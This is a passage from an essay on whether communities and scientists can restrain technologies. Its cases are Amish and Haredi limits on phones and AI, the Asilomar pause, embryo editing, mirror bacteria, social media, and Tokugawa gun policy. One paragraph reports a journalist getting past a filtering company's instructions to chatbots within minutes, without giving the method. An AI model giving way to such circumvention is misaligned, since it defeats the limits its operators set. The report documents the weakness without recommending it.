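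According to Choy, members may not eat with a shunned person or accept a gift from him, though they may give him one. Shunning lasts two to six weeks for a lesser offence. For a serious one, it lasts until the person confesses and repents before the congregation, and other districts in the affiliation observe it too.

Hickey compares the Amish with the Quakers, who also once dressed plainly and expelled people who broke the rules. Quaker children were members from birth, so they had no period of freedom before deciding whether to join. Young people who broke the rules faced expulsion, but many expelled Quakers kept close ties with their old communities and found that they had lost little. During the nineteenth century some Quaker communities relaxed their discipline to keep their members, while others refused and died out. Hickey thinks the Quakers should have been more lenient with young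 people and stricter with those they expelled. He admits that Amish methods might not have saved them, because Quakers spoke the same language as their neighbours and already lived much more like them than the Amish did.

Amish families do not always enforce shunning at home. One man who had left the very conservative Swartzentruber Amish told Hurst and McConnell that his brothers would shun somebody in front of the whole family but not when they were alone. Choy takes this as a sign that relatives are reluctant to punish each other and do so because the church makes them.

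He builds a theory on this in which parents want their grown children to look after them and hope to leave them money in return. But parents who love their children will leave them the money anyway, so a threat to withhold it isn't credible. The church can't see how well a son looks after his parents, but it can see whether he has left, and if he has, its members can press his parents to disinherit him. The limits on schooling and technology also lower what the son could earn, so he gives up less income by spending time with his family.

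Choy's data fit part of this theory. When the value of the parents' buildings doubled, a child's chance of leaving the church fell by about five percentage points. Parents' wealth made no clear difference to whether a child moved away, which the church does not punish. But wealthier families may also be happier or better connected, and Choy concedes that money can help a child move, which could hide any effect of the threat. The theory is more convincing about why people lose so much by leaving than about why they stay. Many Amish believe what their church teaches, and the stricter groups teach that those who leave will go to hell.

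### Relatives, mutual aid and splits

A person who leaves an Amish church usually leaves most of his relatives too. About 400 settlers founded the Lancaster community, and its members still marry within the Amish. The genetic study *Exonic Variation and Its Clinical Impact in 7221 Old Order Amish* cites an estimate that 128 founders account for over 95% of the average genome there.

Close family ties can also help people leave. In Geauga, at least one younger child left in 15% of families where the eldest stayed Amish, compared with 60% where the eldest left. Greksa and Korbin suggest that an older sibling who leaves gives the others a clearer idea of life outside, although something about the home may have influenced them all. A few families lost most of their children, while 78% lost none.

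Members also depend on each other for financial help, which they lose if they leave. Each district's deacon looks after a fund for people in need, and wealthier members may have to give poorer ones interest-free loans to buy a house or start a business.

Members who merely dislike their own church's rules can also break away as a group or move to another settlement. *More Than Forty Amish Affiliations?* (Petrovich, 2017) explains that districts choose which others to associate with. A group that breaks away from its neighbours nearly always finds like-minded churches elsewhere. The settlement in Adams County, Indiana, has divided into at least five groups that do not take communion together. Between 14% and 20% of the people born in Geauga from 1928 to 1957 moved to other Amish settlements. Greksa and Korbin think that some of them wanted a different Ordnung, more often a looser one.

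Amish limits last partly because no single version of them has to suit everyone. Church splits are painful, but they let someone who wants a tractor, or who objects to other people's tractors, remain Amish. Elizabethtown College lists resolving church conflicts among the reasons Amish people found new settlements. They founded 43 in the year to June 2026.

### What outsiders supply

The Amish faith forbids military service, but the American state protects the Amish, so no enemy gains by exploiting their lack of weapons. A company or government competing over AI may have no such protector. Belief was also not enough to sustain the Amish who stayed in Europe. Their numbers dwindled, and their last congregation disbanded in 1937.

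American law also accommodates the Amish. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court exempted them from state laws that required their children to attend school past eighth grade, which they finish at about fourteen. They are also not required to take part in government health insurance or Social Security, the national pension system, so they don't have to pay for a public safety net while maintaining their own.

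The exemptions depend on judges and legislators who are not Amish and could change their minds. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists a Virginia Law Review article by Gage Raley, who argues that the *Yoder* decision could and should be overturned. New laws can also cause conflicts. CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit* (2026) covered a Minnesota dispute in which critics accused a county of criminalising "being Amish".

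The Amish depend on outsiders who do not share their limits. *Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* points out that these communities have no health care providers of their own because they restrict schooling, so they use outside doctors and modern medicine. The Amish also hire drivers, and some parents ask children who have left the church to run errands that need a car. They sell much of what they make to outsiders, or work for them. If everyone lived as the Amish do, there would be no surgeons to treat them and far fewer customers for their goods.

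### The price members pay

Amish limits cut short the schooling of children who are too young to agree to them. Choy cites a survey by Kraybill of 812 Amish adults in Lancaster County, none of whom had gone beyond the eighth grade. The schooling may be good, as the Associated Press reported that Amish pupils in Indiana and Iowa did better than the state average on standardised tests. But it stops when other children are starting to prepare for university or a profession.

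Amish people who stay are not generally poor. In Choy's Holmes County data, the median value of a household's buildings was $60,729 in 1988, almost the same as the median home in Ohio, though the Amish figure may include barns and workshops. Anderson puts Amish life expectancy at 81.2 years, slightly above the American average. The limits are hardest on people who would rather live another way.

People who leave the Amish may lose an inheritance and much of their contact with their families, and they have to look for work without a high-school diploma. Hickey thinks leaving has become harder as the wider economy demands more education. Boys in Holmes County were more likely to leave than girls, and Choy suggests the reason is that boys learn trades that outsiders will pay for, while girls mostly learn to run a home. Greksa and Korbin found no such difference in Geauga. Anderson says those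 who leave tend to stay close to Amish communities, so the break is often incomplete.

The retention rate therefore includes some people who stay because leaving is too hard. It is impossible to say how many. Hickey observes that even Amish adults can't know whether more schooling would have led them to leave, because none of them had it and there is no group of high-school-educated Amish to compare them with.

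### From farms to businesses

Large families keep the churches growing, but they also use up the farmland. A farmer in Geauga needs 40 to 60 acres of reasonably fertile land, while a man who works for wages needs only two to four acres of grazing for the family's horses. Factory work was once grounds for excommunication, but by 1993 about a third of household heads in Geauga worked in factories or the lumber trade, and families could stay near their relatives without farming.

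That limit gave way without a mass departure from the churches. Researchers disagree about whether children were more likely to leave when their fathers did not farm. An earlier study of Lancaster County found that these children were 5.7 times more likely to leave than farmers' children. In Geauga, the families of factory and construction workers were no more likely to lose a child than farming families. Greksa and Korbin wonder whether the studies differ because they cover different periods, or because farming had long mattered less in Geauga.

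Running businesses has put more pressure on Amish technology rules than working for wages has put on membership. Michigan Public (2013) reported that the Amish were taking up new technology faster, partly because more of them were running businesses. The Old Order churches around Holmes County also loosened their farming rules in the two decades before 2010, accepting milking machines, balers and tractors in the field. The Andy Weaver churches resisted even bicycles and power lawnmowers.

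The internet is harder to limit than a baler because somebody who needs it for orders also gets all its other uses. Erik Wesner, who runs the Amish America website, told the New York Times that "the spirit of the internet cuts against the idea of limits", in a report excerpted in Amish America's *NYT*. In the same report, John, who worked a computerised saw at a gazebo company near Lancaster, compared the problem to the car. The attraction is strongest for young people. Peaceful Societies' *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology* (2017) describes them as increasingly drawn to smartphones and computers, often after a shortage of land has kept them from farming. Leaders told Ems they also worried that new technology might weaken people's sense of purpose.

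### Artificial intelligence in Holmes County

Some Amish now use AI. In May 2026 New York Magazine published Erik German's report on the Wengerds, an extended Old Order family in Holmes County. Its opening, carried in QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), describes Daniel Wengerd, a minister who helped his congregation decide to forbid smartphones and social media. The church allows flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and internet access with a religious filter. Daniel had used ChatGPT to help write his wife a Valentine's note, which she found touching but too eloquent to be his.

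Lewis Wengerd, 21, works for a concrete contractor, who asked him to research an excavating machine. His church bans smartphones and he had no computer to hand, so he used his flip phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, which connects callers to a spoken version of ChatGPT. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, which quotes German's account of the call, adds that most of the uses German found were ordinary office work, such as improving client emails, reviewing contracts and tracking production.

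Few of their neighbours have gone so far. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have access to the internet, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Together, those estimates imply that less than 5% of the settlement's roughly 40,000 people, or fewer than 2,000, have tried it. The estimates are Yoder's guesses rather than survey results, and they may miss teenagers, some of whom have easier access to smartphones than their parents.

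The Amish who use AI mostly run businesses. Ian Wengerd, Daniel's cousin, owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 workers and takes on state and federal contracts. Harrison Dupré, in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, quotes him as saying that if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." This small-scale competitive pressure reaches the Amish through their customers. A company that bids for contracts has to keep up with the other bidders, a pressure that a family growing its own food doesn't face.

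The older limits still do some good here. None of the people German interviewed used a smartphone, and they kept the internet almost entirely to the workplace. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old chicken salesman, said that he can't lie in bed for half an hour asking the chatbot things, and that when he goes home he rides a horse or feeds the chickens. Amish churches have long separated work from home in much the same way with electricity and telephones.

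But Lewis's call shows a weakness in rules about devices. A ban on cars works because a car is large, sits in the yard and does one main thing. AI can reach people through any telephone or computer a church already allows, and nobody watching a man talk on a flip phone can tell whether he has called a supplier or a chatbot. A church that wanted to keep AI out would have to forbid talking to it, and rely largely on members to admit when they had.

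## How have other groups fared: Haredi Jews, scientists and social media users?

Lewis Wengerd's call to a chatbot is the kind of thing that worried a group of rabbis who met in Lakewood, New Jersey, in January 2026. They lead communities of Haredi, or strictly Orthodox, Jews, many of whom carry flip phones because those have no web browser. Services that answer by text message had now brought AI to these phones as well. The rabbis planned a communal fast and steps to promote phones that block such services, according to Keene, in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*

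Haredi communities have a strong hold over their members because they can affect where people's children go to school and whom they marry. Scientists have less hold over each other, though they can deny a colleague funding and publication. Social media users can do almost nothing to make each other quit.

### How a kosher phone works

About 1.45 million Haredim lived in Israel in 2025, roughly 14% of the population, according to Cahaner and Malach's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (2025). They belong to many sects and follow different rabbis. As Byron notes in *The Jewish Case Against AI* (2026), no central body governs them, so a ban by one group of rabbis doesn't bind another's followers.

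Israel's Haredi rabbis at first banned the internet outright. *Haredi Society and the Internet*, from the Tel Aviv research institute INSS, describes how they relaxed the ban. As more people came to need the internet for work, the rabbis gave some of them individual permission, and private firms began to sell filtered connections. In 2014 two leading rabbis permitted filtered mobile internet for earning a living. About 15% of Haredim used mobile internet before that ruling, and about 30% did by 2020.

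For everyone else, the Rabbinical Committee for Communications developed the "kosher" phone with the mobile companies. It makes calls but has no text messages, camera, video, radio or internet. The committee decides which numbers it can call. Kosher phone numbers start with their own dialling code, so anyone who receives a call can tell whether the caller is using an approved phone.

Two phones can look alike and do very different things, a problem Amish churches never had with cars. The dialling code solves this by showing which kind of phone a person has, so schools and neighbours can enforce the rule without inspecting it.

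Religion News Service's *Israel's new policy on 'kosher cellphones' is an abomination for Haredi rabbis* describes how Haredi communities enforced the use of kosher phones in 2022. Parents without an approved number could not enrol their children in Haredi schools. A man with an unapproved phone did not count towards the ten men needed for public prayer, and matchmakers shunned the children of families with smartphones. Haredi newspapers could not carry advertisements with secular phone numbers. Vigilantes wrecked phone shops near Jerusalem's largest Haredi neighbourhood and assaulted customers.

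Some American communities use schools in the same way. Kiryas Joel is a village in New York State whose residents are Hasidim (Haredim who follow dynasties of rabbis). Both parents there had to sign and return a form accepting limits on smartphones before their children could enrol, according to The Forward's *Hasidic Village Makes Parents Choose*. These penalties go well beyond Amish shunning in one respect, because they punish children for what their parents own.

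Severe penalties can also be a sign that a rule is failing. Rosenberg and Blondheim, in *The smartphone and its punishment*, found that Israel's Haredi leaders escalated their campaign against mobile phones as more of their followers acquired them. The leaders had contained the danger of earlier phones with the kosher phone, and they turned to harsh sanctions when the smartphone arrived.

### What the system costs, and who protects it

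The committee has blocked more than phone-sex lines. Religion News Service reports that it also blocked government welfare agencies, support centres for victims of sexual and domestic violence, and organisations that help people leave the community. Early in 2026, Israel's Army Radio reported that kosher phones could not reach tens of thousands of numbers, including a psychiatric hotline for suicide prevention. According to The Jerusalem Post, one of the mobile companies told the station that the committee alone chose which numbers to block. A mother of eight told Religion News Service that many women kept a second phone, and complained that the rabbis would not admit to violence in the community.

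The system also depends on state support. In 2022, under a government without Haredi parties, the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, let people move a kosher number to an unrestricted phone. A person could then own a smartphone while appearing to own a kosher phone, because the dialling code would no longer prove which kind they had. In July 2024, the Israeli parliament passed a law that stops people from keeping a kosher number if they switch to an unrestricted phone. The Jerusalem Post put the number of kosher phone users at about 600,000.

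Amish churches rely on exemptions from the law, but the Haredi leadership has obtained a law that helps it see who is keeping the rules. It could lose that help under a different governing coalition, as it did in 2022.

### How many Haredim comply

Most Haredim do not follow the original ban on the internet. The Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy's *State of Haredi Society Annual Report* (2026) found that 68% used the internet in 2024, up from 39% in 2014. The Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022), a telephone survey of 795 people, put the share at about 80%. The two figures are hard to compare, partly because the first excludes smartphone browsing.

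Haredim still use the internet much less than their neighbours, and differently. In 2024 only 53% of Haredi families had a connection at home, compared with 94% of other Jewish families. For WhatsApp, the figures were 39% and 91%. Haredim mostly go online for email, information and government services, and only 14% use discussion groups and social networks. Many use a computer at work or in a paid internet room, where other people can see the screen.

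In the INSS paper, Shlomo Black concludes that the rabbis' methods have been effective. Black cites official figures showing that 70% of Haredim had no phone with internet access in 2020, and a research firm's estimate that 78% of home connections had filters. The conclusion seems fair, but it depends on measuring people against a rule the rabbis had already relaxed. They dropped a ban that few people with jobs could keep, but still controlled much of what replaced it.

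Haredi limits on technology are weakest where they interfere with earning a living. Religion News Service notes that bans on television and secular newspapers worked better than those on computers. Families can do without a television more easily than without an income. In 2025, 81% of Haredi women had jobs, almost the same share as among other Jewish women. The Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy links the spread of the internet partly to these women's entry into skilled work. Dovid, an estate agent in Jerusalem, said that he revered his rabbis but couldn't do his job without a smartphone. Some people carry two phones and show the community only the kosher one.

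Fear of punishment can't fully explain why people comply. In the Israel Internet Association's survey, more than 80% of respondents worried that they would become addicted to the internet and waste time on it, while only 34% worried about marriage prospects or school places. The great majority of those with filters did not want blocked services unlocked. People who disliked their filters may already have removed them, and some respondents may not have been frank with an interviewer. Still, many Haredim seem to want some limit on their internet use for reasons other than fear of punishment.

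### The rabbis' rulings on AI

Haredi rabbis began banning AI within months of ChatGPT's release. In 2023, more than a dozen rabbis of the Skver sect in New York banned all use of AI, calling it "a terrible danger", according to The Forward's *There is no Hasidic ban on tech*. That June, 25 prominent rabbis signed a wider ban on chatbots, according to Sapir. Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it's forbidden to use AI* quotes the text of the ban, which forbids using chatbots by telephone, text or computer, even when a business needs them, and adds that "there is no way of making this permissible."

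The Gur sect adopted a narrower rule in February 2026. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported a ban on any interaction with AI systems, but a fuller account from the same outlet shows that the rabbis mainly meant conversation. Followers may not talk to an AI system, even for work, or use automated customer service that relies on one. They may use some tools that only produce an output, such as a picture, if the sect's supervisory centre approves. This resembles the Amish habit of keeping a device's useful function and removing the one that worries them.

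Other leaders disagree about how much AI to allow. In May 2026 the head of the Satmar sect told his followers to keep away from any device that could reach AI, including kosher phones, Israel National News reported. The Chabad movement, by contrast, asked a computer scientist, Moshe Koppel, in 2025 to build a chatbot that answers from rabbinic literature. Koppel says it should not replace a rabbi.

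Some of the Lakewood rabbis' objections to AI would apply even with a perfect filter. They believe that studying the Torah requires toil (*ameilut* in Hebrew), so a commentary produced at the push of a button defeats the purpose even if it is entirely sound. They also fear that people who get used to an agreeable chatbot will cope badly with friction at home. These objections concern what AI does for people, whereas the older campaign against the internet was mostly about what people might see there.

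Compliance looks poor so far. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), summarising a Times of Israel report, cites a 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University in which 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week and two thirds asked it about religious law. The survey was informal and may well have missed people who rarely go online, so the true share could be much lower. But the founder of the Technology Awareness Group, which installs filters on Haredi devices, admits that the group can't yet control AI effectively.

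Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, tested a computer with a very strict filter in a public centre in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city near Tel Aviv. The filter used to allow only email and government websites. The filtering company now also inserts instructions into some AI systems, telling them what not to discuss. Spiriton got past these in a few minutes. The chatbot then discussed the harms of conversion therapy with a user posing as a religious student attracted to men, and encouraged another supposed student to join the army against his rabbis' wishes.

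A Haredi man whom Spiriton calls David said that attempts to filter AI had made it so inefficient for people's jobs that several of his friends had removed their stricter filters altogether. Trying to control AI had therefore weakened the filtering companies' control over older technology.

The rabbis may end up compromising, as they did before. In 2012 about 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear speeches against the internet. Ayala Fader, an anthropologist who studies these communities, told Keene that the leaders originally wanted a total ban and settled for filters when they saw it was impossible. That compromise worked because a filter can check a website against a list, but nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot might say.

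### The pause at Asilomar

In 1974, biologists paused their own research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms and usually placed inside a bacterium. Unlike Haredi communities, they had no schools or matchmakers to enforce the decision. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if it escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

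In 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. Berg chaired the resulting committee, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*. It asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic method, so some of the people with the most to gain from going ahead had agreed to wait.

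About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause, which had lasted about seven months, with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and researchers were to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. A few experiments remained off limits.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976 and required institutions it funded to follow them. Later in the decade it began to relax them, because the feared accidents had not happened and the risks looked smaller.

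Nobody is known to have broken the pause, which rival laboratories kept without a treaty or inspectors. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and most relied on public grants that an offender might lose. There were no products to sell yet, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first major company in the field, until 1976. Above all, the scientists were waiting for rules that would let them continue. By Maas's definition, Asilomar was a delay and not restraint, so it is better evidence that rivals can stop for a few months than that they can give up a technology.

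The biologists' meeting concentrated on laboratory safety and largely left aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, which some critics thought made the problem easier. Berg doubted that others could repeat the meeting's success at will. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he warned that scientists in public institutions need to act early, because once company scientists dominate a field it will be too late. Companies already do most of the work on frontier AI.

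### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any descendants inherit the change. It became feasible after 2012, when biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In December 2015 the American and Chinese academies of science and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to use such editing to start a pregnancy until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed, but that laboratory research could continue.

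He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos anyway, to try to make the children resistant to HIV. In November 2018 he announced that twin girls had been born from them. Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, because doctors already had safe ways to prevent infection and the editing had not produced the intended change cleanly. A third child from the experiment was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

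The usual controls on scientists did little to stop him. Chinese investigators said he had raised his own money and evaded supervision, so no public funder could refuse him. Several American scientists knew something of his plans beforehand, but none raised the alarm publicly. Journals could withhold recognition only after the children had been born. Working in secret, one person with a modest laboratory could do what almost everyone in the field had agreed not to.

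Governments then strengthened the limit. China made it a crime to implant edited embryos, and the organisers of a third international summit, held in London in 2023, said heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being. Since 2015, the US Congress had barred the drug regulator from considering a trial. In 2019, a group of scientists led by Eric Lander and Françoise Baylis had called in *Nature* for a fixed-length moratorium, after which each country would decide for itself.

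The lack of a market also helped. Parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so few need editing. That protection may be weakening. In 2025 Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing. Its founders say they want to establish whether editing is safe before anyone uses it, but unlike the biologists of 1974, they don't depend on public grants.

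### Mirror bacteria

Scientists acted much earlier on mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 co-authors warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

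They estimated that making a mirror cell would take at least another decade. They asked scientists not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Adamala had been working towards one herself but stopped. In 2025 scientists continued the discussion at a conference in Paris, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

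Funders have strong influence over whether anyone builds a mirror bacterium, because the work would take several specialised laboratories years and be expensive. It would be difficult for anyone to proceed quietly with private money, as He Jiankui did. A mirror bacterium also has little commercial value. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell, and the warning did not cover that work.

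Mirror bacteria are an easier case than most. They are not yet within reach and offer few people any real advantage, so they don't fully meet the first two tests of restraint. The scientists involved gave up a line of research before anyone had built a business on it. There is still dispute over where to stop, since some steps towards a mirror cell, such as building mirror versions of the cell's protein-making machinery, would also help to make drugs.

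### Quitting alone and quitting together

Social media users answer to no rabbis or funders, but many would like to use the platforms less if their friends did too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this in an experiment with more than 1,000 college students. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much each student would value a deactivation that also covered other students at their university. The students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect their money and accounts.

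| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

On average, TikTok users would want $59 a month to leave the platform while others stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Economists who measured only the first amount would take it as TikTok's value to the average user, but it reflects both the pleasure of using TikTok and the wish not to be left out. In the version of their paper published in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025, Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people actively use a platform that they would prefer did not exist.

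Keeping an account therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a student is glad to have it. The same may be true of other groups that say they can't stop because their rivals won't. But the two figures alone don't show whether students are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. That depends on whether a student would still want an account if all his friends had left. Instagram is probably closer to an assurance game, since much of its appeal comes from the people its users know. TikTok may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since it mostly shows videos by strangers, which would still be there if a user's friends left.

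The experiment also made quitting together easier than usual, because the researchers offered to organise it and it would last only four weeks. Students who would pay for a joint four-week break might feel differently about a permanent ban, or might move to another app with the same faults.

### Pledges and age limits

Some parents try to organise the same thing themselves. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most children are about fourteen. The pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same school grade have signed it, so no family has to refuse alone. This suits parents in an assurance game, because they learn that others are willing before they commit. But there is no penalty for a family that signs and then buys a smartphone early, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many families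 keep their word.

Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The law does not punish children or their parents. According to the first official figures, reported in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March. The share who used a platform at all, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

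The fall in account ownership appears to be real. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports statistically significant reductions, particularly on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. But most children who had accounts before the law still had them in March or had made new ones. The regulator blamed the platforms for weak age checks and was investigating five of them.

Researchers at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales found something similar when they followed 408 adolescents from before the law until three months after it took effect. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two thirds had encountered an age check, often one that only asked their age. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and up to 29% had used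 someone else's. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and did not change among the youngest.

Three months is a short trial, and stricter age checks could still change the outcome. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the Australian government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. A drinking age can do some good even if many teenagers break it, because each one who drinks less is healthier. Partial compliance does less good with social media if the students' answers apply to younger teenagers too, because a fourteen-year-old who leaves while four in five of the others stay is still quitting almost alone.

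Australia's social media ban is weak partly because a teenager who uses a borrowed account risks very little. A Haredi parent with a second phone risks a child's place at school, and a biologist who broke the 1974 pause would have risked a grant. Teenagers also have no equivalent of the kosher dialling code to show them which of their friends have really stopped using social media.

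## Did Japan really give up the gun?

The firearms policy of the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603, is the best-known example of a country supposedly giving up a powerful weapon. The shogunate could threaten much harsher punishments than an Australian regulator can. In 1610 it announced that if villagers fought over land or water with guns, bows or spears, it would kill everyone in the village. Most people who cite the policy in English rely, directly or not, on one short book, Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), but Japanese historians have mostly rejected its main claim.

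### Perrin's argument

Perrin taught English at Dartmouth College and had served in the Korean War. According to an essay in the Nippon Foundation library, he learned in Korea that a Japanese army carrying guns had reached the Chinese border centuries earlier. This did not fit the usual picture of a samurai with two swords.

In 1543 Portuguese travellers brought matchlocks, guns fired with a smouldering cord, to the Japanese island of Tanegashima. Smiths soon copied them, and the warlords then fighting over the country bought them in large numbers. According to Perrin, as summarised in *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), one army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle by 1575, and about twenty years later the Japanese landed 40,000 in Korea. Perrin believed that Japan probably had more and better guns than any European country.

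After the Tokugawa family won the civil wars, Japan went back to the sword, spear and bow. Perrin thought the main reason was that the samurai, who had trained for years with these weapons, resented peasants who could kill them after a little practice with a gun. He also thought Japan could safely make the change because foreigners considered it too strong to invade. The shogunate took control of gun making and gradually ordered fewer guns but kept paying the gunsmiths, as RAIN's *Giving Up the Bomb* recounts. Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that the shogunate never officially banned guns, but in Perrin's account they went out of use after 1637 and did not return until American warships arrived in 1853.

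Perrin argued against the belief that nobody can stop a technology once it exists. He admitted that Japan was "no exact analogy" for nuclear weapons, but thought its example proved that people can direct progress and even halt it. That made the book attractive during the Cold War, and the American magazine RAIN reviewed it together with a book on nuclear war. A 2003 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked students what Japan could teach them about saving themselves "from destruction and dehumanization" (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2003).

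People who want to stop frontier AI have the same reason to like the story. Some lists of abandoned technologies still count Japan as a success. Perrin's Japan was a great military power that already had the best weapon of its day and chose to go without it, whereas an Amish church that does without cars has no border to defend. Watt was doubtful even in 1979, because this had happened during a long peace, in a feudal society closed to most foreigners.

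### Guns in the villages

A more basic objection is that the Japanese never gave up their guns. Japanese historians have argued this since the 1980s, but writers in English have mostly overlooked them. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarises their work.

Accounts of Japanese disarmament often begin with the "sword hunt" of 1588. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord unifying the country, ordered villagers to hand over their swords, short swords, bows, spears and firearms. But the next article of his order mentioned only swords and short swords, and he made no great effort to collect guns. His main purpose was to separate warriors from everyone else, and carrying a pair of swords was the mark of a warrior. Villagers could still get permission to keep guns for hunting.

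Two inventories of the weapons officials collected support this reading. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) cites one from Kaga Province that lists 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. Another, from near Osaka in 1590, lists 26 guns and almost 3,000 blades. Later counts make it less likely that villagers just owned few guns at the time.

In Kumamoto, in southern Japan, the local lord found that villagers in some major parts of his domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. Perrin thought guns were disappearing during this period. The same lord ordered villagers to carry short swords and penalised those who didn't. In Matsumoto, in central Japan, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had 200.

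Perrin had some evidence. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* repeats Perrin's quotation from John Rodgers, an American naval officer who visited Tanegashima in 1855 and thought the islanders hardly knew what a gun was for. But that was one visitor's impression of one island. On Shiiba mountain, also in the south, there were 955 households and 436 guns in 1745, and by 1836 the villagers had 586 guns.

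The authorities did take many guns away, which Enomoto's figures don't show. Galindo García breaks down what is probably the same Matsumoto count, in which officials confiscated 500 of 1,040 guns. In another domain, Kishū, they confiscated 8,013 but left villagers with almost 7,000. These controls were serious, but they licensed guns rather than banning them. Japan's strict modern gun laws don't come from these controls. Enomoto traces the modern laws to 1945 and 1946, when the Allied occupation made the Japanese government disarm the population.

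*The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) explains why villagers around Edo, now Tokyo, rarely shot each other even though they owned many guns. They regarded guns as farm tools and used them to frighten or kill animals that damaged their crops. Villages also supervised their own guns. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep using his gun for another year, but the other villagers thought he was selfish and gave it to someone they trusted more.

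Villagers who rose up against their lord, usually to get their taxes reduced, might bring guns to signal with, but they did not fire at people, and the lords did not fire at them. A lord who broke this unwritten agreement risked punishment by the shogunate and the loss of his subjects' acceptance of his rule. This is the closest thing to mutual restraint in the Tokugawa countryside, but it limited only how people used guns, and both sides lived under a government strong enough to punish them. It also failed badly once, in the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, when an estimated 14,000 villagers fought an army many times larger and both sides shot to kill.

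From the 1840s villagers began to see their guns as weapons again, because they feared the growing number of masterless samurai and other armed drifters. An inspection in 1839 had found about 100 guns in Sanbagawa, one of the villages Howell studied. In 1864 the village promised to send two hunters and twelve other gun holders when officials called for armed men. The villagers already had guns, so they only had to become willing to use them as weapons.

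### Guns among the warriors

Warriors did not give up guns either. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro, 2012) finds that gun making continued, though at a lower level, and that the shogun's arsenals kept growing. Marksmanship became one of the traditional martial arts, with its own schools. Lords travelled to Edo with matchlocks on display, and guns appeared at the weddings and funerals of the shogun's family. In the 1820s a Dutch trader watched the governor of Nagasaki set out on a hunt with so many guns, some with their cords already lit, that the trader wondered whether it was really a military inspection. Warriors who paraded their guns like this are unlikely to have thought them shameful.

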